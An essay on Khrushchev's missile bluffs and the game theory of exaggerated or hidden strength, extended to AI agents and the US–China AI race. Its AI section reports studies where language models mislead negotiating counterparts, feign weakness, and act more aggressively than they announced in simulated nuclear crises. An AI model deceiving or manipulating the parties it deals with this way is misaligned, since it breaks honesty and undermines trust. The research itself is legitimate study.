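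The spiral starts from the security dilemma, in which the things a state does to protect itself often make other states less safe (Jervis, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, 1978). According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, war results from misperception in both the deterrence and spiral models. A government adopts a policy that leads to war because it wrongly expects the policy to make the other side comply. In the deterrence model the mistake is to appease an aggressor, and in the spiral model it is to threaten a frightened state, so a government makes matters worse when it mistakes one kind of rival for the other.

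*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models the spiral mathematically. Two governments decide simultaneously whether to buy new weapons. Each would almost certainly prefer that neither did, but would buy if it expected the other to. There is a small chance that a government wants the weapons whatever the other does, and that chance can be enough to make an arms race certain.

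Suppose that 5 per cent of governments always arm, and that another 5 per cent are nervous enough to arm when they face a 5 per cent risk that their rival will. That raises the risk to 10 per cent, which is enough to make a slightly calmer group arm, and so on until everyone arms. Baliga and Sjöström also found that if the two governments can talk first, an arms race can become very unlikely. Talk works because most governments in the model want the same outcome. But the useful messages are reassuring ones, unlike Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles.

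The United States fits the spiral model's picture of a frightened rival better than it fits that of an aggressor. Eisenhower had ruled out preventive war by January 1955, and the Americans' own forecasts show that they were frightened. Khrushchev could not be sure of this, because American bombers surrounded his country and some American officers talked about striking first.

The Americans had even less evidence of what Khrushchev wanted. Soviet leaders were changing their minds about nuclear war almost entirely in secret. A 1953 American magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, which anyone in the United States could buy, reached just 23 Soviet officials as a top-secret document, according to Craig and Radchenko. In March 1954 the prime minister, Georgii Malenkov, said publicly that a nuclear war could destroy civilisation. His rivals, including Khrushchev, used the remark against him when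 they removed him early the next year. Khrushchev soon came to much the same view, but he had seen how sounding afraid of war could hurt a Soviet leader.

### Two thresholds

A boast can deter an attack without setting off a buildup only if q, the probability the rival assigns to the speaker being strong, falls within a certain range. The rival gains G if it attacks a weak speaker and loses D if it attacks a strong one. Its expected gain from attacking is therefore (1 − q)G − qD, which is negative when q is greater than G/(G + D), so the rival does not attack above that level.

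The rival can also arm. New weapons cost it c and, if the speaker is strong, prevent a loss of L. Arming is worthwhile when qL > c, that is, when q > c/L.

In this example, the invented values are G = 10, D = 90, c = 20 and L = 100. The rival does not attack if it thinks the chance that the speaker is strong is above 10 per cent, and it arms if it thinks the chance is above 20 per cent. If its estimate is between 10 and 20 per cent, it neither attacks nor arms. Each of the other rows changes one of these values.

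| Rival | Does not attack if q is above | Arms if q is above | Beliefs that deter without provoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Can arm cheaply (c = 5) | 10% | 5% | None |
| Has much to gain from attacking (G = 60) | 40% | 20% | None |
| Has nothing to gain from attacking (G = 0) | 0% | 20% | Anything up to 20% |

The United States was rich and the Minuteman was cheap for a strategic weapon, so the second row probably fits better than the first. When arming is that cheap, any belief strong enough to prevent an attack is also strong enough to start a buildup. In the last row, the rival would not have attacked anyway, so a boast has no attack to prevent and can only push the rival towards arming.

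The rival's starting belief matters as much as the thresholds. In the first row, a boast that raises q from 5 to 15 per cent succeeds. If the rival already believes 15 per cent, the same boast may raise q to 25 per cent and start a buildup without making the boaster any safer. Khrushchev faced the second kind of rival, because American forecasts were already high when he began to claim that missiles were in production. On these assumptions, his claims came too late to add much deterrence but could still help keep American fears high.

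A good defense of Khrushchev is that an attack would have been far worse for him than an arms race. If it would have been 100 times worse, a boast that lowered the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point was worth making even if it made an arms race certain. A leader who takes the risk of attack seriously should therefore accept a considerable risk of provoking an arms race.

The effects of the buildup weaken that reply. New American weapons could destroy more of the Soviet force on the ground, so the United States would lose less in a war against a strong Soviet Union. If D falls from 90 to 40, the rival holds back only if it sees at least a 20 per cent chance that the boaster is strong, up from 10 per cent. The boaster then has to be more convincing to get the same protection.

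The example also treats strength as a single thing, although a threat depends on both weapons and the will to use them. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis explains that deterrence can fail when the two sides disagree about how much harm one of them can do or how likely it is to do it. Khrushchev boasted about how much harm he could do, but each time he let a Berlin deadline pass, he gave the Americans evidence about how likely he was to do it.

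### How large a force to claim

A state can choose how much strength to claim. Khrushchev could have hinted at ten missiles or at a thousand, and the number mattered greatly because a few missiles are enough to retaliate, while a disarming first strike takes hundreds.

Suppose each Soviet missile had a one in five chance of surviving an American attack and an even chance of destroying an American bomber base in a Soviet surprise attack. McNamara counted about 60 such bases in 1961.

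| Soviet missiles | Chance that at least one survives an American attack | Bomber bases destroyed in a Soviet surprise attack, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 2 |
| 20 | 99% | 10 |
| 60 | Almost 100% | 30 |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 58 |

If one surviving missile was enough to deter Eisenhower, as Khrushchev believed, then 20 missiles would have deterred him about as well as 300. But 20 missiles would have left most of the American bombers untouched, while 300 could have destroyed nearly all of them on the ground. Each missile Khrushchev claimed beyond the first 20 or so added almost no protection and made it look more like he was preparing to strike first.

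The numbers depend on the pads staying hidden. If the Americans had found them all, the chances of survival would all have fallen at once, and a larger force of the same kind would have helped much less than it does in the table. The 300 would also have been less of a threat to an American force with more bombers on alert.

Khrushchev's claim to have "enough" missiles left the Americans to work out a number from their own list of targets. A vague boast like this can be more provocative than a claim to have 300 missiles, even though it sounds more modest, because listeners base their estimate on what they fear most.

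### Planning for the worst case

Military planners seldom prepare for the average of what they expect. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will have 50 missiles and a 10 per cent chance that it will have 500. The average is 95 missiles, but a planner who wants to be 95 per cent sure of having enough has to prepare for 500, because preparing for only 95 leaves a 10 per cent chance of falling far short.

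Suppose the analyst had started with a 4 per cent chance of 500 missiles, and a boast raised it to 10 per cent. The average would rise only from 68 to 95, but the planner's requirement would jump from 50 to 500, because the chance of 500 missiles would now exceed the 5 per cent that the planner is willing to ignore. The requirement can fall just as sharply when a satellite photograph rules out the high figure.

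A boast that hardly anyone believes can therefore have a large effect on what a government buys. This helps explain how Khrushchev could have influence even though American analysts discounted much of what he said. His influence is hard to measure, because the effect of a small change in belief depends on how close planners already were to the threshold for buying more. In 1957 the high figure was the agencies' main forecast, so for several years planners had reason to prepare for hundreds of missiles without any boast.

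Planning this way can be sensible. With a 10 per cent chance of 500 missiles, it makes sense to prepare for them if the loss from being unprepared would be more than ten times the cost of the extra weapons. This is the c/L threshold again, with L very large. McNamara made a similar case for extra missiles as insurance. The weak point is L, because a planner who treats any shortfall as the end of the country will find almost every purchase justified, and will overlook the danger that the purchases frighten the other side into building the missiles it did not have.

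### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Khrushchev both exaggerated his forces and kept them secret, and secrecy can deter an attack even without exaggeration. Baliga and Sjöström asked in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) when secrecy deters an attack with drawbacks that both sides would accept.

In their model, a big power has advanced weapons and a small power does not. The small power can pay to develop them, but the attempt may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost very little, and the big power decides whether to attack. The big power's leader may be a dove, who would never attack; a hawk, who would attack even an armed country; or an opportunist, who would attack only if he thought the small power was unarmed. There is a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy", meaning that he values the weapons more than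 a normal leader would and might share them with terrorists.

Suppose that 40 per cent of possible leaders of the big power are doves, 50 per cent are opportunists and 10 per cent are hawks. If inspectors reveal whether the small power is armed, its chance of being attacked is 60 per cent if it is unarmed and 10 per cent if it is armed, so it has a strong reason to arm. If nobody can see whether it is armed, the chance of attack is the same either way. The small power then has less reason to buy weapons, because they are useful only once a war has begun.

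Doubt can therefore take the place of weapons, and in some cases even the big power is better off not knowing whether the small power is armed. This depends on how much the weapons cost. If they are very expensive, the small power would not build them even under inspection, so the big power gains nothing from doubt. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably build them anyway, and an opportunist would prefer inspections. Doubt helps everyone in the big power only when the cost is somewhere in between. Even then it can hurt the small power, because some opportunists will guess wrongly and attack when it is armed.

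An armed small power may also prefer to keep quiet. If it showed its weapons, the big power might conclude that the small power's leader was dangerous and attack. Baliga and Sjöström mention Israel, whose silence about its nuclear weapons may deter its enemies without inviting sanctions or a regional arms race.

The model fits part of Khrushchev's policy well. He put off building a large ICBM force and relied on American uncertainty to protect him. It also fits his refusal of "open skies". In the model, only opportunists among the big power's leaders demand inspections, because hawks and doves would do the same thing whatever the inspectors found. Khrushchev seems to have suspected Eisenhower of being an opportunist.

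The big power in the model can choose whether to attack, but it cannot build more weapons. The model therefore leaves out a peaceful reason for a frightened government to want inspectors, which is to find out how much it needs to buy. This makes the model little help in judging whether Soviet secrecy was worth the American buildup it encouraged. The model also describes silence rather than boasting, because the small power gets its protection from refusing inspectors and never has to claim anything.

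A state may also face more than one enemy. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, from the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, models a country with one adversary that would attack it if it were weak and another that would attack to stop it from becoming strong. Whether the country should leave both guessing depends on how hawkish they are and how good their intelligence is. Saddam Hussein was in a similar position with Iran and the United States. Khrushchev's problem was harder because both risks came from the United States. He worried that it would attack him for being weak, but he also had to avoid alarming it by looking strong.

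### Why states keep each other guessing

In these examples, one side starts with a secret. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) models two states that start with the same information. They decide how much to arm and then bargain, and if the bargaining fails, they fight with whatever they have built. Each still has a reason to keep the other guessing about how much it has built, although this creates a risk of war.

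American certainty about the size of the Soviet arsenal would not last. If the Americans were sure that the Soviet Union had built 100 missiles, they would offer terms suited to a country with 100 missiles. The Soviet leader could then build only four, spend the rest of the money on housing, and accept the same terms. The Americans would realise this and stop being sure. Khrushchev did something similar when he cancelled most of the R-7 bases and went on bargaining as if he had built them.

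The result is discouraging because it means better diplomacy would not remove the uncertainty. As long as each side can secretly choose whether to arm or save money, it will want to choose unpredictably. Making weapons more expensive does not reliably help either. In later work on arming before a crisis, Meirowitz and Morelli found that it can make destructive wars more likely. It would help if each side could see what the other has built, but the example of the opportunist shows why the weaker side may refuse to allow this.

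### Why a strong state may look weak

If claiming strength can make a rival arm, a strong state has a reason to hide its strength. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) starts from the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 American-led forces were advancing through North Korea, and China wanted to stop them before they reached its border. It issued warnings, which Washington dismissed because it saw no serious preparations for war. But China had secretly moved over 300,000 soldiers into Korea. They hid by day, and if an aircraft appeared while they were marching they had to stand still, on pain of being shot. In late November the American command, thinking it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese soldiers, launched what it hoped would be the final offensive, and the Chinese decisively defeated it.

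China hid its army even though deploying it openly might have deterred the Americans. Slantchev argues that a strong state in this position has two incompatible aims. It wants its rival to think it strong during bargaining, so that it gets better terms, but if bargaining fails, it wants the rival to have thought it weak and so be unprepared.

In Slantchev's model, one side, which may be strong or weak, makes a demand. Its rival can accept the demand, fight with the forces it has, or pay to mobilise more before fighting. He assumes that mobilising is worth the cost only against a strong opponent. Suppose it raises the rival's chance of victory by 40 percentage points against a strong opponent and by 10 against a weak one, and costs the equivalent of 20 points. The rival then mobilises if it thinks the chance that its opponent is strong is above (20 − 10)/(40 − 10), or one third. If mobilising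 were useless against a weak opponent, the threshold would be 20/40, which is c/L from the earlier example.

A strong state will therefore sometimes make the modest demand that a weak state would make. If the rival initially thinks strength and weakness are equally likely, the strong state in this example pretends to be weak half the time. After a modest demand, the rival then sees a one-in-three chance that the state is strong, which is just low enough that it doesn't prepare. If the rival expected to suffer badly from being caught unprepared, it would mobilise on weaker evidence, and the strong state would pretend to be weak less often, even though it would gain more from surprise.

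Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, similarly describes a situation in which determined states act as if they were not determined, to catch the other side unprepared. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. The Russians were almost certain they would win, but the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not convince the Russians just by saying its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have given away the advantage of striking first.

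These cases suggest that silence would have been safer for Khrushchev than he may have thought. If strong states sometimes keep quiet, the Americans could not have taken Soviet silence as proof that the launch pads were empty. The Soviet Union later behaved more like Slantchev's strong state. Mihalka sums up its policy from 1955 to 1981 as pretending to be strong when it was weak and merely equal when it was strong.

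The comparison with Korea is limited because China was about to fight, while Khrushchev had no intention of fighting. China therefore gained from surprise, and the Americans would have had weeks to respond. Khrushchev could gain nothing from surprise and gave the Americans years to respond, so his reason to keep quiet was to avoid an arms race he could not win.

### Conditions that make exaggeration provoke

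A boast is more likely to provoke when more of these conditions hold, but no single one is decisive. They mainly concern the choice to arm. The preventive-war model gives a separate test for when fear of future weapons leads to an attack.

- The rival can arm cheaply compared with what it fears losing. The United States was much richer than the Soviet Union.
- The rival was not going to attack anyway, or already believes in enough strength to hold it back. Eisenhower had rejected preventive war, and his intelligence agencies already expected a large Soviet force.
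- The claimed force looks big enough for a first strike. A dozen hidden missiles could have threatened American cities, but the "sausages" and the threat to wipe out all opponents suggested a force that could destroy the American bombers on their airfields.
- The claim is about weapons still in production. When Khrushchev announced serial production in early 1959, he gave the Americans a reason to build and, by implication, time to do it.
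- The rival cannot check the claim but has seen something true that supports it. The R-7 tests and Sputnik were real, and until the satellites flew the Americans could not show that the missing missiles did not exist.
- The rival's planners prepare for the worst case, and some of them gain from a high estimate. McNamara bought missiles as insurance, while the US Air Force, which gave the highest forecasts, wanted more missiles of its own.
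- The speaker makes demands at the same time, so that the rival takes a defensive bluff for aggression. Khrushchev began to claim production in the same month as his Berlin ultimatum, and the Americans could not see that he had privately ruled out a nuclear war.
- The speaker cannot make the claim true before the rival finds out. In the Second World War, as Mihalka recounts, the German propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, threatened Britain with the V-1 flying bomb long before it was ready, and Germans began to ask why their government was not using it. Khrushchev needed the R-16 to replace his imaginary missiles with real ones, but the satellites were photographing his bases before he had more than a few of them.

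## AI agents that misstate their strength to one another

An AI agent, a program built on a language model that acts for a person or an organisation, can be in much the same position as Khrushchev. It may have private information about its own money, computing power or skill, and may gain by exaggerating them. Its counterpart can back off, but it can also acquire more resources or act before the other agent gets stronger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists such gaps in information among the main sources of risk when AI agents interact.

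Researchers have tested how language models bluff, though mostly about things other than strength. Here, "bluff" and "lie" describe what the models write and do, whether or not they have anything like a human intention.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the study closest in setting to the missile bluff. It had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a tournament of simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose its real action from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and each could later compare the other's announcements with its actions.

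| Model | Action matched the announcement | Action was more aggressive | Action was less aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

The averages don't show how Claude's mild actions differed from its more severe ones. When it chose mild actions, they matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where the serious nuclear options begin, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this in the record but failed to adjust.

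Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made opponents de-escalate. Payne counted 268 nuclear moves, from warnings to strikes, where he could observe the opponent's response. The opponent de-escalated after a quarter of them, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike. No model made even a symbolic concession.

The rules explain some of this. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, so conceding usually meant losing. In one scenario, players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". Twenty-one games is also a small sample for judging a model's character. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 written scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers,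 but a model gave the same answer five times running on only 43 per cent of prompts.

Payne based his two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union between about 1958 and 1962. One leader, "Premier Beta", is recognisably Khrushchev, an unpredictable man of humble origins who likes dramatic gestures. But the simulator showed each side an assessment of both forces every turn, so the model playing him could not have tried Khrushchev's bluff, and the models could mislead each other only about what they would do.

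In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary nations. The models tended to escalate, and some fell into arms races.

Talk can also calm a rival. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two agents choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. Each did best by attacking while the other waited. War broke out in 65 per cent of games when the agents could not communicate and in 42.5 per cent when they could post public messages. Many messages offered restraint in return for restraint, which fits Baliga and Sjöström's result on reassuring talk. The agents had no forces to exaggerate, so the experiment didn't test the effect of boasting.

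### Haggling, poker and Diplomacy

Bargaining experiments bear more directly on strength, because a trader is strong if it can do well without the deal. A seller that could get $1.00 for a bag of rice elsewhere would gain by convincing the buyer that it could get $1.80. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five language models haggled over goods like rice and soap. In some games one side knew both sides' limits, while the other knew its own limit and only a range for its counterpart's. Another model scored the informed side's honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for helpfulness even against its own interest. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they seldom lied outright but regularly misled. The uninformed side was slightly too trusting.

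Yet misleading the other side did not help. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took 70 per cent of the gains. The uninformed side made ambitious offers, and the informed side conceded. Deception worked much better in a simpler game. Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, found that models which chose to deceive another model in a cheap-talk game succeeded 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Talk may have mattered less in the bargaining because a negotiator can respond to the offers and ignore the other side's claims.

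Agents can sometimes profit by pretending to be weak. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers with more to gain from a deal imitated buyers with less to gain, to avoid paying more, at an average rate of 13.8 per cent per negotiation. Buyers with less to gain imitated those with more at a rate of 1.3 per cent. Slantchev's strong states also pretended to be weak, but they did so to gain surprise.

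Poker players claim strength by betting money. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) ran seven models through 1,000 hands. Grok 4 scored highest for bluffing, but Claude Opus 4.6 won about four times as many chips. Poker has a serious limitation as a guide to the missile bluff, because a bluff in poker never starts an arms race. A player who fears a strong hand can fold or call, but cannot build a better one.

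In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, players can build new armies, but everyone can see every army on the board, so players can't misstate their strength. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked the promises that language models made over eight games each. The models' lies were again about intentions, and they most often broke promises to support another player or to join an attack.

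### An experiment on claimed strength

None of these experiments varies how strong an agent claims to be and measures whether its counterpart arms or attacks. There seems to be no published experiment that does, though one would not be hard to run.

An experimenter could give agent A either 5 or 50 units of force and hide the number from agent B. A script would then send B one of four messages at random: nothing about strength, a claim to have 5 units, a claim to have 50, or a claim to be producing 50. The experimenter would tell B only that A's side may send any message it likes. B would then estimate the chance that A is strong, and attack, build more force or wait. In half the games, B would be unable to build. Comparing the two halves would show how much the risk of an arms race reduces the benefit of boasting.

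The experimenter should choose payoffs that make the right response known in advance. Under the payoffs in the first example of the previous section, B should attack if it thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that A is strong, and arm if it thinks the chance is above 20 per cent. The experimenter could then tell whether B believed the claim too readily or responded badly to what it believed.

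The scripted messages would measure the effect of a claim but not whether models make such claims unprompted. A second round should let A write its own messages and record what A gains or loses after B responds. The wording should not mention missiles or superpowers, since a model trained on accounts of the Cold War might repeat what happened in it.

The experimenter needs about 290 games for each combination of message and rules to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in arming from 20 to 30 per cent at the usual significance level. With eight combinations, that is about 2,300 games per model. This is far more than Payne's 21, but the games would be much shorter, and Jensen and colleagues collected over a hundred times as many answers.

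### How agents differ from states

A company with access to the model behind a rival's agent can estimate how often the agent bluffs by running it a thousand times, which nobody could do with Khrushchev. Suppose one agent in five is strong and strong agents always say so. If tests show that weak agents make the same claim 80 per cent of the time, the claim raises the probability that an agent is strong from 20 per cent to only 24 per cent. If weak agents make it 10 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 71 per cent. Testing therefore makes habitual exaggeration safer, because rivals learn to discount it.

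Testing a model does not reveal what resources its owner has given it, and the behaviour it does reveal can change with the situation. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's median highest action was 175 on a scale that ended at 1,000, compared with 900 in games with a deadline. A rival that had tested it only without deadlines would have greatly underestimated how high it would go under one.

Copying can also make exaggeration more dangerous. An owner with enough computing power could add hundreds of copies of an agent in a day, whereas new missiles took years. When building strength is that quick and easy, it can be worth responding to even a slightly believable boast. The boaster can also add copies to make its claim true before anyone finds out, which Khrushchev could not do with missiles, but its rival may be adding copies too.

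An AI agent's exaggerated claim of strength should do less harm if others can check it at once. A developer could allow this by showing a counterpart the agent's code, instructions and accounts. But code that proves an agent's strength may also reveal how to defeat or copy it, much as a tour of Khrushchev's launch pads would have exposed them to attack.

The speed of AI agents is mostly a danger, because agents that act within seconds could respond to a false claim before anyone had checked it. The Americans had years to find out that Khrushchev lacked the missiles he claimed, but in Chupilkin's basic game almost every war began in the first round. Quick verification would help only if the agents had to wait for the result.

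If an agent's counterparts share what they learn, one exposed false claim damages its credibility with all of them, which discourages bluffing. But a boast aimed at one rival may also reach the others. If each of 20 listeners independently has a 5 per cent chance of arming in response, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. Adding a third agent to Chupilkin's game raised the share of games that ended in war from 65 to 81 per cent. A boast to a large audience is therefore riskier unless the audience keeps good records.

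Training by reward is probably the most worrying difference. In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025), a program trained by reward and another based on game theory both learned to bluff, as good poker players should. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small language model to maximise its profit from haggling, with no special reward for deception. It won better prices, but its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. When the same model learned both roles together, it closed fewer deals, and in some conditions the combined gains fell by up to 14 per cent of the total available.

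Each of those negotiations was separate from the others, so the reward never reflected the harm of a counterpart coming back better prepared. An agent trained this way could learn to exaggerate where it is harmless and keep doing so in settings where rivals can arm. Khrushchev made a similar mistake when he took the Suez crisis as proof that missile threats worked.

### Disclosure, tests and rules

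The most ambitious remedy is for agents to reveal their strength to each other. Suppose two agents are contesting something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If each thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects 55 from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both that much. If they reveal their strength, they may find that the real odds are 60 to 40. Fighting is then worth 50 to the stronger agent and 30 to the weaker one, so both prefer a 60–40 split.

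Neither agent will want to disclose its strength first. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) studied agents that can commit to disclosing private information if the other side makes a suitable commitment too. States would struggle to make such a promise binding, but a program can in principle read another program and confirm what it will do. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that this may be impractical because it requires agents to reveal their source code. Even readable code would not show whether an agent had described its owner's bank balance or weapons correctly.

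Honest disclosure can also hurt the weaker agent. In the example, the stronger agent could respond by demanding almost 70, because the weaker one expects only 30 from a fight. The agents therefore have to commit to the split as well as to the disclosure. Even then, if the weaker agent could have obtained an even split by bluffing, it loses 10 by being honest and may refuse to take part. In economic theory, *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that a party able to prove its private information can end up worse off than if it could not prove it.

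In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) told language-model trading agents either exactly how much their counterparts valued each good or only which good they preferred. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72 to 86. Several models used the exact values to make counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. The experimenters imposed the disclosure, and it concerned values rather than strength, but the results suggest that more information can lead to worse bargains.

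Partial disclosure is a promising compromise. A trusted third party could confirm that an agent can retaliate effectively without revealing its methods or the full extent of its abilities. In the previous section's example, 20 hidden missiles deterred an attack about as well as 300, so a certificate for "at least 20" would have given nearly all the protection and caused much less alarm. Certification would not have helped Khrushchev in 1959, because he had nothing to certify and refusing would have looked like admitting it.

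Independent testers could check an agent's abilities, as *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes for agents that overstate their competence to win work from other agents. The tester would publish a signed record that lets others rerun the tests, so a tester that took bribes would risk exposure. Exaggeration becomes unprofitable when passing the tests and keeping up the pretence cost more than the false claim earns. But good tests are expensive, and an owner can replace the model after it passes. A test that confirms real strength may also give rivals a sound reason to arm.

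Rules against false claims need a way to check those claims. If a false claim earns an agent's owner $10,000 and one in five is discovered, the fine has to exceed $50,000 to deter it. A digital signature is not enough. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out that signing an agent's published description of itself proves who made the description, not that it is true. Vague claims, such as Khrushchev's "enough", are even harder to police.

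Weak agents would be better off under a rule that forbids overstatement but allows silence than under a duty to disclose everything, because they could keep rivals uncertain without giving them a false reason to arm. Enforcement would depend on agents having lasting identities, since an owner whose agent is caught lying could otherwise restart it under a new name.

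## Claims of AI strength by companies and governments

Governments and AI companies also make claims about the strength of AI systems. A company that promises a far more powerful model next year is usually addressing investors and customers, but foreign governments can hear the promise too.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated the story of an AI race as a separate risk from the race itself. They wrote soon after China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI. They worried that developers who believed they were in a race would cut corners on safety, and that governments that believed the same would be more likely to come into conflict.

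### DeepSeek and Sputnik

In late January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released R1, a language model that rivalled American ones though it was trained with a small fraction of the computing power most people thought necessary. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, because investors feared efficient models would need fewer of its chips.

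Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how officials, Chinese state media and online forums interpreted the R1 model. China's state news agency announced that R1 had put China in the lead. American officials took it as a reason to build data centres faster and tighten controls on chip exports. Liu and Widder describe a circular argument in which people use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race. The officials' conclusion had some basis, since better methods also make each chip more useful. But they had wanted more data centres before R1 appeared, much as the US Air Force had wanted more missiles before Khrushchev boasted.

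Unlike Khrushchev, DeepSeek let others test its claims about performance by publishing the model, which anyone with enough hardware could run. The cost was harder to check. In a technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1, DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people repeated the figure as the cost of the whole project. The model's visible performance made this less certain figure easier to believe, just as the R-7 tests had made Khrushchev's claims about missile numbers easier to believe.

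RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but pointed out that the United States owned far more chips, and better ones. A high test score shows that a country can build a good model, but not how many copies it can run.

DeepSeek has since been fairly modest. When it released V4, it said the model trailed the best American ones by about three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. A company that publishes its models has little to gain by claiming a lead that users could quickly disprove.

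### The missile gap as an argument about AI

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, compared the missile gap with a future "AGI gap", a feared foreign lead in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. His second example was the Manhattan Project, which American scientists joined for fear of a German atomic bomb, although Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt. He feared that well-meaning researchers would one day persuade the United States to spend perhaps $84 billion a year on a sprint for AGI against an opponent that was not sprinting. He advised first checking whether the opponent was sprinting, by tracking chips, government spending and whether leading scientists had stopped publishing.

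Readers objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight and had picked cases in which people overestimated their enemies. The Americans had also underestimated the Soviet Union, which built an atomic bomb much sooner than they expected. Belfield largely agreed, and replied that he meant to offer a cautionary tale, not a general rule. A similar warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) allowed that some sprints are justified.

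Belfield's history is less convincing where he suggests that fear of the missile gap brought American ICBMs forward by about five years. By his own timeline, the United States first tried to launch one in June 1957, two months before the successful Soviet test.

The comparison returned in the autumn of 2026, when Americans were arguing over whether to slow AI development. Vagle (2026) argued in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expected a slowdown to hand China victory were misreading Beijing's capabilities. About three weeks earlier, the columnist Marc Thiessen had used the same history to argue the opposite in *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026). He wrote that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in ICBMs, the United States could have caught up by speeding up production, but that a lead in AI might be permanent because better AI helps to build the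 next generation. He took this argument from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which makes AI-driven weapons.

Thiessen makes the missile race sound safer than it looked at the time. People who feared a gap thought Soviet missiles might destroy the American bombers before the United States had enough missiles of its own. His point about AI is more serious, but it depends on whether the leader can keep its methods secret. An article in Lawfare argues that so far leaders have often failed to do this, and that when a leader speeds up, its competitors tend to as well. But methods spread partly through publication, and a developer can choose not to publish.

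If a lead could become permanent, the loss from falling behind would be enormous, and even a barely believable report of a rival's lead could justify a rush to catch up. False reports would then be more dangerous than they were in 1958, and checking them would be more valuable. The prospect of a permanent lead would also help anyone who profits from alarm. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. The companies' interest in the race, like the Air Force's interest in a high missile count, is a reason to examine their claims but does not show that they are false.

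### What happens when rivals know each other's strength

Accurate information can make a race more dangerous, though it seems the obvious cure for a false alarm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

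A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster. The table applies the formulas to two teams.

| Enmity | Maximum skill | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's skill | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
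| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A race is safest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals', because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less to gain from taking a risk. When teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. If teams also know their rivals' skill, the danger comes when the race is close.

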